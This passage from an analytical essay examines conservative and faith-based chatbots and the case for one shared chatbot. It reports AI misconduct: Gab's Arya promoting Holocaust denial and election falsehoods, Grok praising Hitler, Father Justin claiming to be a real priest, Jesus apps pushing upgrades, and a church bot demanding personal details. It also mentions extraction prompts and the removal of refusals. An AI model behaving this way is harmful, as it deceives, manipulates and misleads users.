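The resulting model is more compliant, but it does not reflect Republican or Muslim views. Hartford treats the stripped model as a foundation on which each group can build its own alignment, which he calls "composable alignment". The group would still have to write the doctrine and train the model on it, or put it in a system prompt. The removal may not be neutral either, because whoever writes the script has to decide which answers count as biased. Refusals are easy to recognise, but a reader of Hartford's post asked how anyone identifies a biased answer, and whether deleting it just introduces a bias in another direction.

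Torba blurs the difference between removing refusals and adding a doctrine. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, quotes him as saying that unrestricted AI "starts talking about taboo truths no one wants to hear". GNET connects this with "Tay's Law", a far-right saying that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist. The saying refers to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting slurs and Holocaust denial within hours of its release in 2016. But Tay learned from the people who wrote to it, so its posts are better evidence about them than about AI. Gab's own chatbot, Arya, also counts against Torba's theory, because Gab would not have needed to give it a list of beliefs if an unrestricted model reached them unaided. When WIRED used prompts designed to reveal Arya's instructions, the reply listed the beliefs it was to hold, including that the 2020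 election was rigged and that climate change is a scam.

The claim that every group deserves a model also applies to groups that most people would not want to have one. Hartford published a rebuttal on his own site, written by GPT-4, that includes the question of what happens when a hate group wants one. WIRED reports that by 2024, users of the message board 4chan had adapted a copy of Meta's model into chatbots that experts considered capable of promoting violence. Hartford argues that people are responsible for what they do with a model, as they are with a knife or a car. This explains whom to blame after a crime, but not whether anyone should have released the model.

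### GIPPR and its supplier

GIPPR lasted about a month in its first form. TUSK, the browser company behind it, then said OpenAI had forced it to take the chatbot down. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI forces shutdown of conservative ChatGPT-powered AI bot, creator claims*, TUSK said OpenAI had cited its rules on "deceptive activity and coordinated inauthentic behavior" and told the company to keep users safe. Bermant himself said OpenAI had objected to a chatbot without a leftist agenda.

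OpenAI did not immediately respond to Fox Business, so TUSK is the only source for both the shutdown and the stated reason. The reason is puzzling if TUSK reported it accurately, because GIPPR declared its politics openly. OpenAI may have had some other conduct in mind, or it may have applied a broad rule clumsily. The reports don't establish that OpenAI acted against GIPPR for being conservative.

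GIPPR had returned by November 2023, when TUSK offered it in the company's mobile apps (TUSK, 2023). A later announcement, TUSK's *Gippr AI Chatbot*, promotes a new version trained on speeches by conservative leaders, policy papers from right-leaning think tanks and articles from conservative media, but doesn't name the underlying model. The company was still expanding the product in September 2025, according to TUSK's *Private AI Search Engine Respecting Conservative Users Values Announced* (2025). These announcements show that TUSK kept selling GIPPR, but not how well it represents conservative thought.

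### Truth Search

Truth Social's assistant, Truth Search, also depends on a supplier. Brookings found that the conservative articles Truth Search cites often had little to do with the question. When Brookings asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, Truth Search cited one article about public broadcasting and others on subjects such as Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. A user who followed those links would learn what conservative outlets were writing about that week, but not the conservative case against funding broadcasters.

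### Arya

Gab opened its chatbot platform in January 2024 with Arya as the default. Within weeks it had 91 other "characters", among them Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Mother Teresa. According to WIRED, Arya's instructions were to treat the Holocaust as exaggerated, to oppose vaccines and to present the "great replacement", a racist conspiracy theory about immigration, as real. A chatbot's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but Arya's answers matched the instructions. It told WIRED that Trump had won the 2020 election and that climate change was a scam.

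Torba did not deny any of this. He told WIRED that the platform was "unbiased and uncensored in that it allows various views to be presented", including views that dispute mainstream accounts, and that people evidently wanted it. He claimed 100,000 new users a week and, when asked for evidence, replied that he was the chief executive and had given the number. His description fits the platform better than it fits Arya, the default chatbot. Gab's left-leaning characters criticised him, and one called his views "reprehensible", but a user who opened the site without choosing a character got Arya and its list of fixed beliefs.

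Gab responded to the criticism by giving Arya more reach. In July 2025 it let users of the social network X summon Arya into public conversations by tagging its account. In its report *Gab AI*, FCAS, an advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism, counted more than 56,000 replies within a few weeks and found antisemitic conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial among them. FCAS is inconsistent about how Gab made Arya, saying both that Gab trained the model on posts from its own network and that no public information about the training exists. But its account of the output matches what WIRED had found more than a year earlier. Torba described Arya's position on the right as "a foundational feature".

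In 2026 Gab was still promoting that position. *A.I. Hall of Horrors*, from the partisan blog deepd1ve, describes a Gab promotional page for its "right-wing" chatbot Arya. The page compares Arya's answers on the Washington Post's open-source political bias test with earlier results for the big companies' models. Gab ran the test itself, so the comparison is not an independent finding.

### Grok

Grok's reputation as the "anti-woke" chatbot comes mainly from Musk's remarks. In December 2022 he wrote that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. A few months later he talked about a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He was promising accuracy rather than a conservative chatbot, so Grok is an odd case for the makers' argument that a declared slant is valuable.

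Grok disappointed many conservatives when it launched in late 2023. According to The New Republic, it told a user that trans women are women, and the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained that it was nearly as woke as ChatGPT. Musk replied that the internet, which xAI had used to train Grok, was "overrun with woke nonsense" and that Grok would improve. He also promised to move it closer to political neutrality.

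The changes became easier to see in 2025. In February, according to PolitiFact, users found that someone had manipulated Grok's responses so that it wouldn't name Musk when asked who spread misinformation. In May, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted and cast doubt on the Holocaust. Futurism quotes a Grok post that said a rogue employee had made an unauthorised change and that xAI was adding safeguards. A chatbot's explanation of its own faults is weak evidence, and Futurism notes that a similar excuse followed an earlier incident.

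Musk also complained about particular answers. In June, after Grok wrote that right-wing political violence in the United States had been deadlier than left-wing violence, he accused it of "parroting legacy media" and said the company was working on it. On 4 July he announced an improved Grok. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI used a new system prompt to instruct Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them.

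Days later Grok posted antisemitic stereotypes, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by taking it offline for a time. The timing suggests that the new instructions were the cause, but Musk had also announced broader improvements, so timing alone doesn't establish the cause. Torba was delighted. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes him as writing "Incredible things are happening", and he told Gab's users that Grok had briefly done what Arya did by design.

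xAI did not return Grok to its earlier politics. The Decoder describes a New York Times analysis that reran old system prompts through xAI's developer service to recreate earlier versions. It found that the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right overall, sometimes directly after Musk had complained. On one question, about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Grok first answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates.

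The July episode didn't stop the government from adopting Grok. In September 2025 the US General Services Administration offered every federal agency "Grok for Government" for 42 cents. In June 2026 Grok, which Musk's company SpaceX was then offering, still used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones in the Post's test. When Vance complained about the politics of AI's makers, he nevertheless named Musk as a possible exception.

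### Progressive counterparts

Comparable products on the progressive side are harder to find. The nearest counterpart is Dean.Bot, though it represented a candidate rather than progressives in general. A political action committee built it in January 2024 to support Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. The chatbot imitated Phillips and told voters that it was an AI. GZERO Media reports that it ran on OpenAI's technology, and that OpenAI shut it down within days and suspended its developer because the company didn't allow political campaigning with its software. Yen (2024), in *OpenAI Shuts Down ChatGPT Use in Bot Supporting Dean Phillips*, calls this OpenAI's first action against the use of its technology in a campaign.

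Gab's left-leaning characters are not good counterparts either. One is named "Far-Left Helen", which suggests a conservative company's idea of a progressive rather than a chatbot progressives would make for themselves. LeftWingGPT and the left-leaning models from Brown University came from researchers who were not trying to attract users.

If there really are more conservative chatbots than progressive ones, there are several possible reasons. By the makers' own argument, ChatGPT already suits progressives, so they have less need of an alternative. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *The Road to MechaHitler* that what conservatives call bias is often just a fair summary of expert opinion, so progressives have little to correct. TUSK, Gab and Truth Social were all selling conservatives an alternative to a mainstream browser or social network before they offered a chatbot, so they had an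 audience and a sales pitch ready. Progressive groups may also build chatbots without advertising them as progressive, or journalists may pay more attention to the conservative ones.

Events could help decide between some of these explanations. If demand drives the emergence of politically branded chatbots, a general-purpose chatbot that moved clearly to the right should bring progressive rivals into the market. If their emergence depends on an established alternative platform, those rivals would appear more slowly.

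### Does one bias justify the opposite one?

Brookings accepts that mainstream chatbots lean left but rejects conservative alternatives as a remedy, because it expects them to polarise people further. In reply, Bermant appealed to balance across the whole market, saying that without GIPPR "the world of AI will remain highly unbalanced".

His reply is somewhat persuasive on questions of value. Someone deciding whether the state should tax inheritance more heavily may learn more from two committed advocates than from one. But that person has to consult both, and marketing a chatbot to conservatives as an escape from ChatGPT does little to encourage this.

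The reply fails on questions of fact. When Arya tells a user that Trump won the 2020 election, it adds a false belief rather than offsetting a left-leaning answer about taxes. Krugman goes further and argues that the only way to move Grok to the right was to get it to accept conspiracy theories. Arya's record fits that claim, but it is too strong as a general rule, because a maker can build a conservative chatbot that is honest. The right-leaning economics answers that Graham and colleagues wrote for their experiment were factually defensible, and Bermant's original complaint was about what schools should teach children about gender, which is largely a dispute over values.

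The makers are also inconsistent about what they are correcting. Bermant told Fox Business that his team was open to developing a chatbot with no bias. If such a chatbot is possible, one with the opposite bias is at best a stopgap. If it's impossible, as Torba's remark about every chatbot implies, the case for a choice of slants is stronger, but no maker can claim to be free of bias. TUSK nevertheless called the original GIPPR the only "fair and balanced" chatbot in operation, and titled a later press release *Get Unbiased Conservative Viewpoints From This Gemini Alternative AI Chatbot*.

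### Does openness cure a slant?

Regulators' thinking about deception gives some support to the makers' third premise. According to The New Republic, the US Federal Trade Commission has proposed that a company may be breaking consumer law if it distorts a system's outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives". Under that wording, a company that openly calls its chatbot conservative would face less legal risk than one that secretly slants its answers.

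Still, users learn very little from a label such as "conservative." They can't tell from it that a chatbot has instructions to doubt the Holocaust, and many conservatives who chose Arya for its views on taxes or immigration would be appalled to learn of those instructions. WIRED had to coax them out of the chatbot. Some people who read the answers may also never see the label. Visitors to Gab's own site know roughly what to expect, but FCAS points out that Arya's replies also appear on X, where readers may never have heard of Gab.

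The makers could fairly answer that "helpful assistant" reveals even less, and that critics should ask OpenAI and Google for the same detail. This is a good argument for more disclosure by everyone. A maker that took it seriously would publish its system prompt, describe its training examples and announce changes to either. The New York Times could trace Grok's shift because its reporters had the old prompts to test, and they could learn far more from those than from the word "anti-woke".

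The argument can also count against a product popular with the right. Musk promised that Grok would be truthful and neutral, then had its answers changed after some of them displeased him. By the makers' own standard, that is worse than what TUSK did with GIPPR, because GIPPR stated its slant in the answer itself.

### Is a small maker independent?

A company that builds its chatbot on another company's model can suddenly lose access to it. GIPPR and Dean.Bot both ran on OpenAI's technology, and both disappeared soon after launch. One was conservative and the other supported a Democrat, so the risk isn't limited to one side. Truth Search similarly depends on Perplexity. TUSK still relies on an unnamed model, so its customers can't tell whether the same thing could happen again.

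Hartford's solution is to own the model. He trained WizardLM-Uncensored on four rented data-centre processors and estimated the run at about 26 hours, so a small group could do the same work. On his podcast, Torba claims this kind of independence for Gab, saying the company has its own "uncensored" model. He also says it integrates other AI tools, and WIRED could not establish what Gab had built its chatbots on.

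Owning a copy of a model doesn't remove the influence of whoever made the original. Hartford's training data came from ChatGPT, and his script removed only the answers it recognised as refusals or bias. The remaining answers still carried ChatGPT's way of explaining things, which he compares to a big brother teaching a little brother. A conservative group that started from his model would be free of OpenAI's rules but would still inherit some of ChatGPT's tendencies.

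A company with complete control of its model is independent, but the community it claims to serve still is not. xAI builds Grok itself and needs no permission from OpenAI. Even so, the answer Grok gave its users about the greatest threat to their civilisation changed overnight because its owner had disliked the old one.

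## The case for chatbots built on a faith

The case for political chatbots begins with a complaint about bias. Makers of religious chatbots often share it, but they also have an argument that would hold even if ChatGPT were fair. Believers already ask chatbots moral and personal questions. The answers shape how they think as they are repeated over months and years, so the community has reason to want a say in them. The community also has texts and authorities that its members recognise, so people can check whether a chatbot represents the faith accurately.

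### A text to check against

The Catechism is an official statement of Catholic teaching, so if Acutis AI misreported it, any user with a copy could prove the mistake. Conservatives have no official document that settles what they must think about military intervention, which is why Rozado had to write his own definition for RightWingGPT.

A user first has to check that a chatbot's quotations are real. In 2023 Josh Fixler, a rabbi in Houston, played his congregation a recorded sermon and then revealed that AI had written it. The sermon quoted Maimonides, the medieval Jewish scholar, but Fixler told Richter (2026), in *From churches to chatbots*, that as far as he could tell the chatbot had made the quotation up. The user also has to check that a real text has the authority the chatbot gives it. Magisterium AI's answer about women deacons gave journal articles more authority than they have.

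Neither check helps much when the religious text doesn't address the user's question. An article in Christianity Today warns that a chatbot built on the Bible may answer such a question confidently, whether or not the answer is orthodox. A user can learn from the Catechism that Christians must forgive, but not whether to lend money again to a brother who never repaid the last loan, and two faithful priests might disagree about that.

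### What believers ask

Matthew Sanders, the founder of Longbeard, grew up Protestant and became a Catholic as a student. He had constant questions, Google gave him contradictory answers, and he couldn't phone his priest every time. He designed Magisterium AI as a research tool for people like his younger self, and for scholars and priests. Forbes Croatia reports that within three weeks of the launch, users were asking it subtle moral and personal questions. Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* says that a growing share of users are lay Catholics, particularly young Western men, who ask about pornography, anger and guilt.

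Embarrassment may explain part of this. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) reports that a growing number of spiritual seekers find AI "non-judgmental". Christianity Today's *Should We Bring AI into the Church?* (2025) quotes a manager at Gloo, the Christian technology company, as saying that people using its chatbot were "getting more personal than with most pastors". Much of this evidence comes from companies describing their own users. People may use ChatGPT differently, since half of the Christian questions put to it are attempts to understand the Bible, according to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*.

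Sanders told The Christian Post (*Catholic AI chatbot used by over 180K people*, 2024) that he built the chatbot because Catholics were already asking ChatGPT about Church teaching. He objected that ChatGPT was likely to make things up and didn't show its sources. ChatGPT can now search the web and cite pages, which partly meets the second objection, but a web search isn't built to rank a papal encyclical above a blog post about it.

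### Digital catechesis

Catechesis is the Christian term for instruction in the faith. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026), Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, a team led by Gloo employees, argue that chatbots already provide a kind of it, which they call "digital catechesis". They contrast it with the harms AI companies usually guard against, such as a dangerous recipe, where a single reply does the damage. With catechesis, each reply may be harmless, but hundreds of replies that share the same assumptions gradually teach the user what counts as wisdom and whose authority matters, even if the developer doesn't intend this.

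The researchers call those shared assumptions "Procedural Secularism". A chatbot that follows this pattern avoids theological commitments, puts individual autonomy and well-being first, and uses the language of therapy or broad consensus. Skytland and Llewellyn give examples in a shorter post with the same title. When asked about forgiveness, a general-purpose chatbot tends to describe a way of coping rather than a moral calling, and when asked about purpose, it offers self-actualisation rather than vocation. They object that such answers consistently leave out what a Christian would consider most important, though they don't call the answers bad.

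Some evidence suggests that general-purpose chatbots do answer this way. Gloo's researchers found that models scored lower by Christian criteria than by general ones, and Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots mentioned religion far less often than people expected. But these studies examined the answers, not their effect on readers. Gloo's test scores one reply to one question, so it can't detect an effect that builds up over years. The claim that such answers form people rests on Christian teaching about how repeated practices shape desire and habit. The claim is plausible, since schools and sermons shape people too, but nobody has shown how large the effect is for someone who also has parents, friends and a church.

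The argument isn't specific to Christianity. Skytland and Llewellyn suggest that others could build similar tests for Islamic, Jewish, Buddhist or secular humanist ideas of a good life. The same argument applies to Gloo's own products. If repeated answers shape people, a Christian chatbot that explains forgiveness badly will shape them badly, and they may trust it more because their church recommended it. Christianity Today's interviewer, a sceptic, asked Brad Hill of Gloo whether a church sends a confusing message when it warns members about chatbots and then puts one on its website. Hill accepted that the church takes on a greater responsibility. He said its leaders should try to break the tool first and make sure it answers as the pastor would.

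In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, about AI. According to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), he warned that handing decisions to machines may encourage "the search for ready-made answers" and weaken people's judgement. Someone who asks a Catholic chatbot to settle every moral question runs that risk even if each answer correctly states Church teaching.

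### Catholic chatbots

Magisterium AI treats the Church's documents as its authority. When the writer for Catholic Stand asked how to pray more contemplatively, it replied with a structured guide, with each footnote linked to an original source. Sanders compares it to a law library, which holds the law but isn't a judge. He says it has no teaching authority, and he resists making it sound like a priest.

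Ephrem, Longbeard's planned model, would find the teachings and saints relevant to a user's situation and then recommend readings, prayers, habits or virtues to develop. Sanders calls this "a saint in your pocket". According to Forbes Croatia, the idea worried members of Longbeard's board, who thought a character that seemed too human might confuse people about what AI can offer.

It would also be harder to check. Readers can use a footnote to confirm that Teresa of Ávila wrote a sentence, but not that her advice suits a depressed 19-year-old. Michael Baggot, a bioethics professor on the board, says that Ephrem will send users to their priest when it lacks the context to answer a complex spiritual question well. That safeguard will work only if Ephrem can detect when it lacks context, and outsiders can't test this before the release.

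Acutis AI has a wider scope, as its makers promise a Catholic answer to everything. One of them, Thomas Cooney, told Fox News that he and his brother couldn't trace the moral framework behind mainstream chatbots, and that morals shouldn't come from "some tech CEO or even some ethics team". But the Catechism covers moral questions such as theft and lying, and doesn't explain fractions or how to choose a used car. So on most everyday questions, a Catholic perspective either changes nothing or reflects the makers' own judgement, which users can't look up.

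Parents can set time limits, restrict use during homework hours and receive an alert when a child asks about a dangerous topic. These controls don't depend on doctrine, and a secular family might want them too. The controls may also discourage some of the questions a religious chatbot could help with, because a teenager who doubts the faith or feels guilty about sex may not say so where a parent can read it.

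### Gloo and the smaller churches

Gloo treats a large collection of Christian material as its authority. Steele Billings, then its chief AI officer, told Christianity Today that the company starts with Microsoft's tools for responsible AI and adds its own standards and Christian sources. Gloo says the answers draw on respected pastors, theologians and authors. This is a looser standard than Magisterium AI can use, because no council decides which pastors are respected.

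A single congregation can also serve as the authority. Concordia Lutheran Church supplied its sermon archive and a series of "Ask Anything" videos to Faith Assistant, a chatbot Gloo owns. Gloo's *AI for Christ* calls the result the first Lutheran GPT model. Richter reports that Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in Vallejo, California, made a custom version of ChatGPT that uses his own sermons to prepare material for small groups. Lester wrote the sermons, so he is well placed to check whether the chatbot is faithful to them.

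Gloo is more cautious in its technical documents than in its marketing. On its product page, it promises that every response is "designed to reflect biblical truth". In its instructions, it warns developers that looking up sources reduces fabrication but doesn't verify that a given sentence appears in them, and tells developers to check quotations and attributions before showing them to anyone. Users who never read the instructions can't tell whether a developer did so.

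### Apps that speak as Jesus

Just Like Me, a California company, sells video calls with an animated Jesus. Its chief executive told AP that the model was trained on the King James Bible and on sermons (*From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus*, 2026). The company hasn't said whose sermons, so users can't tell which preacher's theology the avatar repeats. *Text With Jesus*, an app on the App Store, offers chats with Jesus, the Holy Family, apostles and prophets, and these characters can learn facts about the user over time.

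A chatbot that speaks as a religious figure hides the difference between a text and someone's interpretation of it. Magisterium AI can quote a Gospel passage and then explain it, so a reader can accept the passage and question the explanation. When an avatar of Jesus explains the passage, both seem to come from Jesus.

Some users respond strongly. Siraj Raval, who calls himself an atheist but regularly attends a church in Idaho, told Richter that an app called TalkToHim made him feel "listened to by a presence that was divine" and that it was better than reading the Bible. In an interview in the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?* (2023), a scholar compares such "godbots" to the oracle at Delphi, whose puzzling words seemed to come from elsewhere. The scholar argues that users only need to feel that AI surpasses humans, and don't have to be gullible or even religious.

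Jeffrey Tinsley, the founder of Just Like Me, told ChurchLeaders that his product is a "reflection of Jesus' teachings—not Jesus himself", and that he believes most users understand this. His company nevertheless invites them on its website to "Talk to Jesus for spiritual companionship". According to AP, Cameron Pak, a Christian software engineer who reviews such apps, requires them to identify themselves clearly as AI and rules out any that offer to pray for the user, "because the AI is not alive".

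### Buddhist, Hindu, Muslim, Jewish and Sikh chatbots

Two Buddhist projects show that chatbot makers within one religion can choose different authorities. Kyoto University's BuddhaBot began with early scriptures such as the Suttanipata. Its creator, Seiji Kumagai, had thought AI and religion incompatible until a monk challenged him in 2014 to help reverse the decline of Buddhism. Emi Jido, from the company beingAI, relies on a living teacher. Jundo Cohen, a Zen priest, ordained the chatbot in a ceremony in 2024 and continues to train it from his home in Japan.

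Both teams have been slow to release their work. AP reports that BuddhaBot is available only by request and that a group in Bhutan has access. Jeanne Lim, beingAI's founder, has held back Emi Jido after years of training, partly because of ethical questions. She compares it to a child who needs values before going out into the world. Peter Hershock, a practising Buddhist at the East-West Center in Honolulu, says that perfecting one's effort is crucial to Buddhist spirituality, so a machine that offers to remove the effort is dangerous even if it quotes scripture accurately.

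GitaGPT answers Hindus' questions using the Bhagavad Gita. According to tportal's *Što se dogodi kada umjetna inteligencija počne govoriti u ime Boga*, researchers found that some Hindu chatbots would, in certain circumstances, justify violence as a person's dharma, or duty. CBC News had earlier recorded similar answers from GitaGPT. In the Gita, the god Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna that he has a duty to fight, but Hindus have long debated what this means, and Gandhi read the battle as a struggle within the self. So a chatbot that quotes the verse correctly may still misrepresent Hinduism by applying it to a user's own quarrel.

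Many Hindu traditions also hold that a teacher passes on more than words. *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026) quotes Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk, who accepts that AI may help with information and training but says "it can't actually transmit spirituality".

QuranGPT is a Muslim counterpart. Muslims regard the Quran as the literal word of God, so an invented verse would be serious. Scientific American quotes a warning that people who mistake a model's inventions for the Quran or the New Testament "could be severely misled", though the warning is general and does not report a failure by QuranGPT. Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, told AP that Islam's prohibitions on depicting human-like figures have led some Muslims to ask whether AI should be forbidden altogether. The problem of depiction would apply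 to an animated imam but not to a plain text search of the Quran.

Jewish users can consult AI rabbis, which tportal mentions without describing how any particular product has performed. Fixler's example of an invented Maimonides quotation comes from a general-purpose chatbot, so it doesn't show how reliable AI rabbis are. If anything, it supports Sanders' argument for building chatbots on a checked library.

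Sikhs have set the strictest limits on AI. The makers of the chatbot KhalsaGPT largely abandoned it after deciding that AI wasn't reliable enough for sensitive religious questions. Sikh leaders have also issued a worldwide ban on AI depictions of their gurus and scripture. Sikhs honour their scripture as a living guru, which may help explain why a chatbot that rewords scripture troubles them more than a search tool troubles Catholics.

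### Fixed teaching or fitted answers

The makers of Magisterium AI and Acutis AI promise answers that follow Catholic teaching whoever is asking, so an atheist who asks about contraception should get the same doctrine as a bishop. Dennis Petri accuses Gloo of fitting its answers to the user instead. In Five4Faith's *The Ghost(writer) in the Machine*, he describes its chatbot as "calibrated to tell you what you already think".

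Gloo's documents partly support him. In its launch announcement, Gloo promised responses "driven by your profile and selected faith alignment", and it tells developers that the chat adapts its content and tone to user profiles, an organisation's settings and feedback. Billings told Christianity Today that when a church signs up, Gloo's software copies the statement of faith from the church's website and answers in line with it. Gloo's *Completions V2*, a guide for developers, describes a choice of evangelical, Catholic or mainline Protestant perspectives. *Grounded Completions* describes a further option, a neutral perspective that isn't specific to any faith.

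But fitting an answer to someone's church is different from fitting it to their opinions. Suppose a Catholic who uses contraception selects the Catholic setting and asks whether contraception is wrong. If the chatbot follows the setting, it will tell him that the Church teaches that it is wrong, which he may not want to hear. If it also adapts to his profile, it might soften the answer once it learns that he disagrees. Gloo's documents don't explain what a profile contains or how far feedback can change the theology, so Petri's charge could be true for individual users but is unproven. The charge doesn't apply to a chatbot on a church's website that follows the church's statement of faith, because every visitor gets that church's teaching, whatever they believe.

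Writing for Christian Daily International, Petri is also wrong to claim that Gloo's chatbot and a conservative chatbot are "the same product with different labels". GIPPR offers everyone one conservative position, which makes it more like Magisterium AI than Gloo's chatbot. Petri is more convincing when he says that a worldview anyone can install with a system prompt is only "a costume". Gloo itself describes the choice of tradition as a prompt-level setting and not a guarantee, and Graham and colleagues found that describing an economist in a prompt changed a model's tone more than its views. Gloo's library may give its chatbot's worldview more substance, since the model receives Christian texts as well as an instruction.

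Gloo can reasonably defend adjustable answers. Baptists baptise people who can profess the faith for themselves, while Catholics baptise infants, and a software company shouldn't decide between them. But Gloo's product page promises both "biblical truth" and customisation for an organisation's "unique beliefs". A Baptist church's chatbot could then tell new parents to wait before baptising their child, while a Catholic parish's could tell them not to wait. Each answer would accurately reflect its church's teaching, but the Bible can't require both.

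### Father Justin

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a lay-run group in California that explains and defends Catholicism, released a chatbot in the form of an animated priest called Father Justin. The group's IT director, Chris Costello, said the character honoured real priests and was "authoritative yet approachable", according to America Magazine (2024). He was confident that nobody would mistake it for a human.

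The chatbot's doctrine was mostly sound. In The Lamp's *Electric Priest*, a writer describes spending about two hours trying to trap it with questions about abortion, heretical popes and whether his grandmother was in heaven. He got no answer he could reasonably complain about. But one user said it had tacitly approved of her marrying her brother, and another said it had allowed a baptism with Gatorade, although Catholic baptism requires water. When people asked it for absolution, the forgiveness of sins that only a priest can give, it recited the standard formula.

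A check against texts can miss a problem like that recitation. As far as the reports show, the words of absolution were correct. The problem was that a computer program was saying them to someone who might believe the absolution was valid.

Father Justin also insisted that it was real. Al-Sibai, in *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers*, reports that it claimed to live in Assisi and to have felt called to the priesthood from a young age. At least part of this came from its makers, whose backstory for the character, according to Catholic Herald, said he had been a priest for 25 years and belonged to the Diocese of Assisi. They had also stated that he was no substitute for a real priest, but the character they wrote contradicted this.

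Within days, Catholic Answers replaced him with a lay character called Justin. In a statement quoted by Catholic News Agency, the group said, "We won't say he's been laicized, because he never was a real priest!" The writer for The Lamp then asked the new Justin to baptise him, and it replied that it was a virtual assistant, not a real man. In *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha* (Christian, 2024), the group's president, Christopher Check, said he was "no less resolved" to use the technology. His colleague Jon Sorensen argued in an interview quoted by Church Times that Catholics who don't try to understand AI will fall behind on it, which is a reason to build a Catholic chatbot but not to present it as a priest.

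### Can software give spiritual counsel?

Some critics think that spiritual guidance requires a person, so removing the collar doesn't satisfy them. The scholar Harris Wiseman argues that such guidance depends on a relationship between two people with bodies, and that exchanging text reduces it to solving problems. He considers this a limit of language models that better training can't remove. Steven Croft, the bishop of Oxford, argues from Christian belief that the faith is "inherently personal" because God became a human person. In his encyclical, Leo also worries that people who talk to chatbots might lose the desire to seek out other people at all.

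Makers reply that they want their chatbots to connect people with each other. Hill says that Gloo's church chatbots answer questions about service times but offer to connect the user with someone at the church when the conversation becomes sensitive. This answers Leo's worry better than Wiseman's, if it works. But Gloo also promotes its chat as "a personalized, trusted companion for life's meaningful questions", and the chat would be of little use for that purpose if it referred every such question to a person.

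Religious leaders may agree about AI more than the public quarrels suggest. tportal reports that in a study of 28 leaders from six religions in Britain, most saw a useful role for AI in administration, education and information, but nearly all objected to its use in spiritual life. Magisterium AI in its present form mostly keeps to the uses most of them accepted, while Ephrem, as Sanders describes it, would extend into spiritual life.

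### Charging for counsel

Just Like Me charges $1.99 a minute for its Jesus chatbot, or $49.99 a month for 45 minutes. ChurchLeaders signed up for a free trial that would later cost $39.95 a month, and still paid $24.75 for a 24-minute video call. Some critics online called the product blasphemous, and others said it resembled practices Jesus condemned.

Charging for a religious chatbot isn't obviously wrong. Churches collect donations, and Christian counsellors and publishers charge for their work. The objection is more serious when the chatbot sells upgrades while speaking as a sacred figure. Graham Martin, an atheist podcast host, told AP that Text With Jesus gave very good answers, but that its Jesus then encouraged him to upgrade to a premium version. A believer may find that harder to refuse than the same offer in a pop-up window. Charging by the minute also rewards a company for keeping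 a lonely person talking, which conflicts with Tinsley's hope that the app will move people closer to a community.

Some chatbots ask for personal details instead of money. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, a large Pentecostal church founded in Nigeria, has a chatbot called Apostle Stephen. When the journalist Adam Fenton asked it about churches in Coventry, it demanded his name, email address and phone number before it would answer. He declined, and it led him through a prayer of salvation, then asked for his details again. A church may need a phone number to welcome a newcomer, but it could wait until he asks to be contacted.

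Sanders sees "a lot of opportunism" in the market and warns against "AI wrappers", products that put a religious design on an existing model without grounding it in religious texts. Magisterium AI also runs on other companies' models, so his distinction depends entirely on the library of religious texts and how well the chatbot uses it. The test is sensible, but it favours the company that has spent years digitising Church documents.

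### Who speaks for the faith?

The magisterium is the Catholic Church's teaching authority, but the Vatican hasn't formally approved the chatbot named after it. Sanders says the name describes the contents of the chatbot's library. John Arnold, a bishop in England, endorsed the product in 2024, though one bishop's endorsement isn't the Church's approval. He said that it wasn't "dictating anything that hasn't been approved as being Magisterium of the Church". That was too generous, because by then its library also held works of theology and philosophy.

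Catholics know whose approval of a chatbot would count, but Sunni Muslims, Baptists and Hindus have no authority equivalent to the pope. According to tportal, researchers who looked for official religious rulings on AI found only a few, including the Sikh ban and a Vatican document on AI ethics. In most faiths, therefore, a chatbot's maker is the first to decide what it will teach.

Gloo's researchers tried to avoid taking sides among Christians. They define "Christian" as a set of values shared by major traditions that accept the Bible as "canonical and true", and leave out disputes between denominations. This reduces arguments but doesn't end them, because Christians also disagree about what it means for the Bible to be true. The tradition settings for developers offer evangelical, Catholic and mainline Protestant perspectives, but no Eastern Orthodox one.

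Billings told Christianity Today that Gloo wouldn't stop a Muslim organisation from using its technology. The organisation would have to replace the Christian material with its own and decide which scholars and schools of Islamic law to include. A mosque could make that choice for its own members, but the resulting chatbot would not represent the views of Muslims in general.

Lutherans have the same problem on a smaller scale. Their churches disagree about whether women can be pastors, so whatever Concordia teaches about this in its videos, the "first Lutheran GPT model" will contradict what many Lutherans hear in their own churches.

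## The case for one chatbot that serves every side

Makers of conservative and Catholic chatbots complain that general-purpose chatbots leave out their communities' outlooks. Some people who agree would still rather improve the chatbot everyone uses, partly because they see problems with giving each community its own. They have proposed that the shared chatbot show several viewpoints side by side, stay neutral, or adopt whichever outlook the user requests.

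### Why Petri turned down a conservative chatbot

Dennis Petri, director of the International Institute for Religious Freedom, declined a 2026 invitation to help train a conservative chatbot and explained why in an essay for Christian Daily International. He still accepts that a model trained on mainstream text will seem biased to anyone who feels the mainstream has drifted away from them, and he thinks a conservative perspective deserves a hearing.

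His first objection is that if a team can make a chatbot reliably conservative, its conservative answers are no evidence that conservatism is true, because anyone could instruct the same model to answer as a progressive, a Marxist or a medieval Scholastic. He therefore calls an outlook installed by instruction a "costume".

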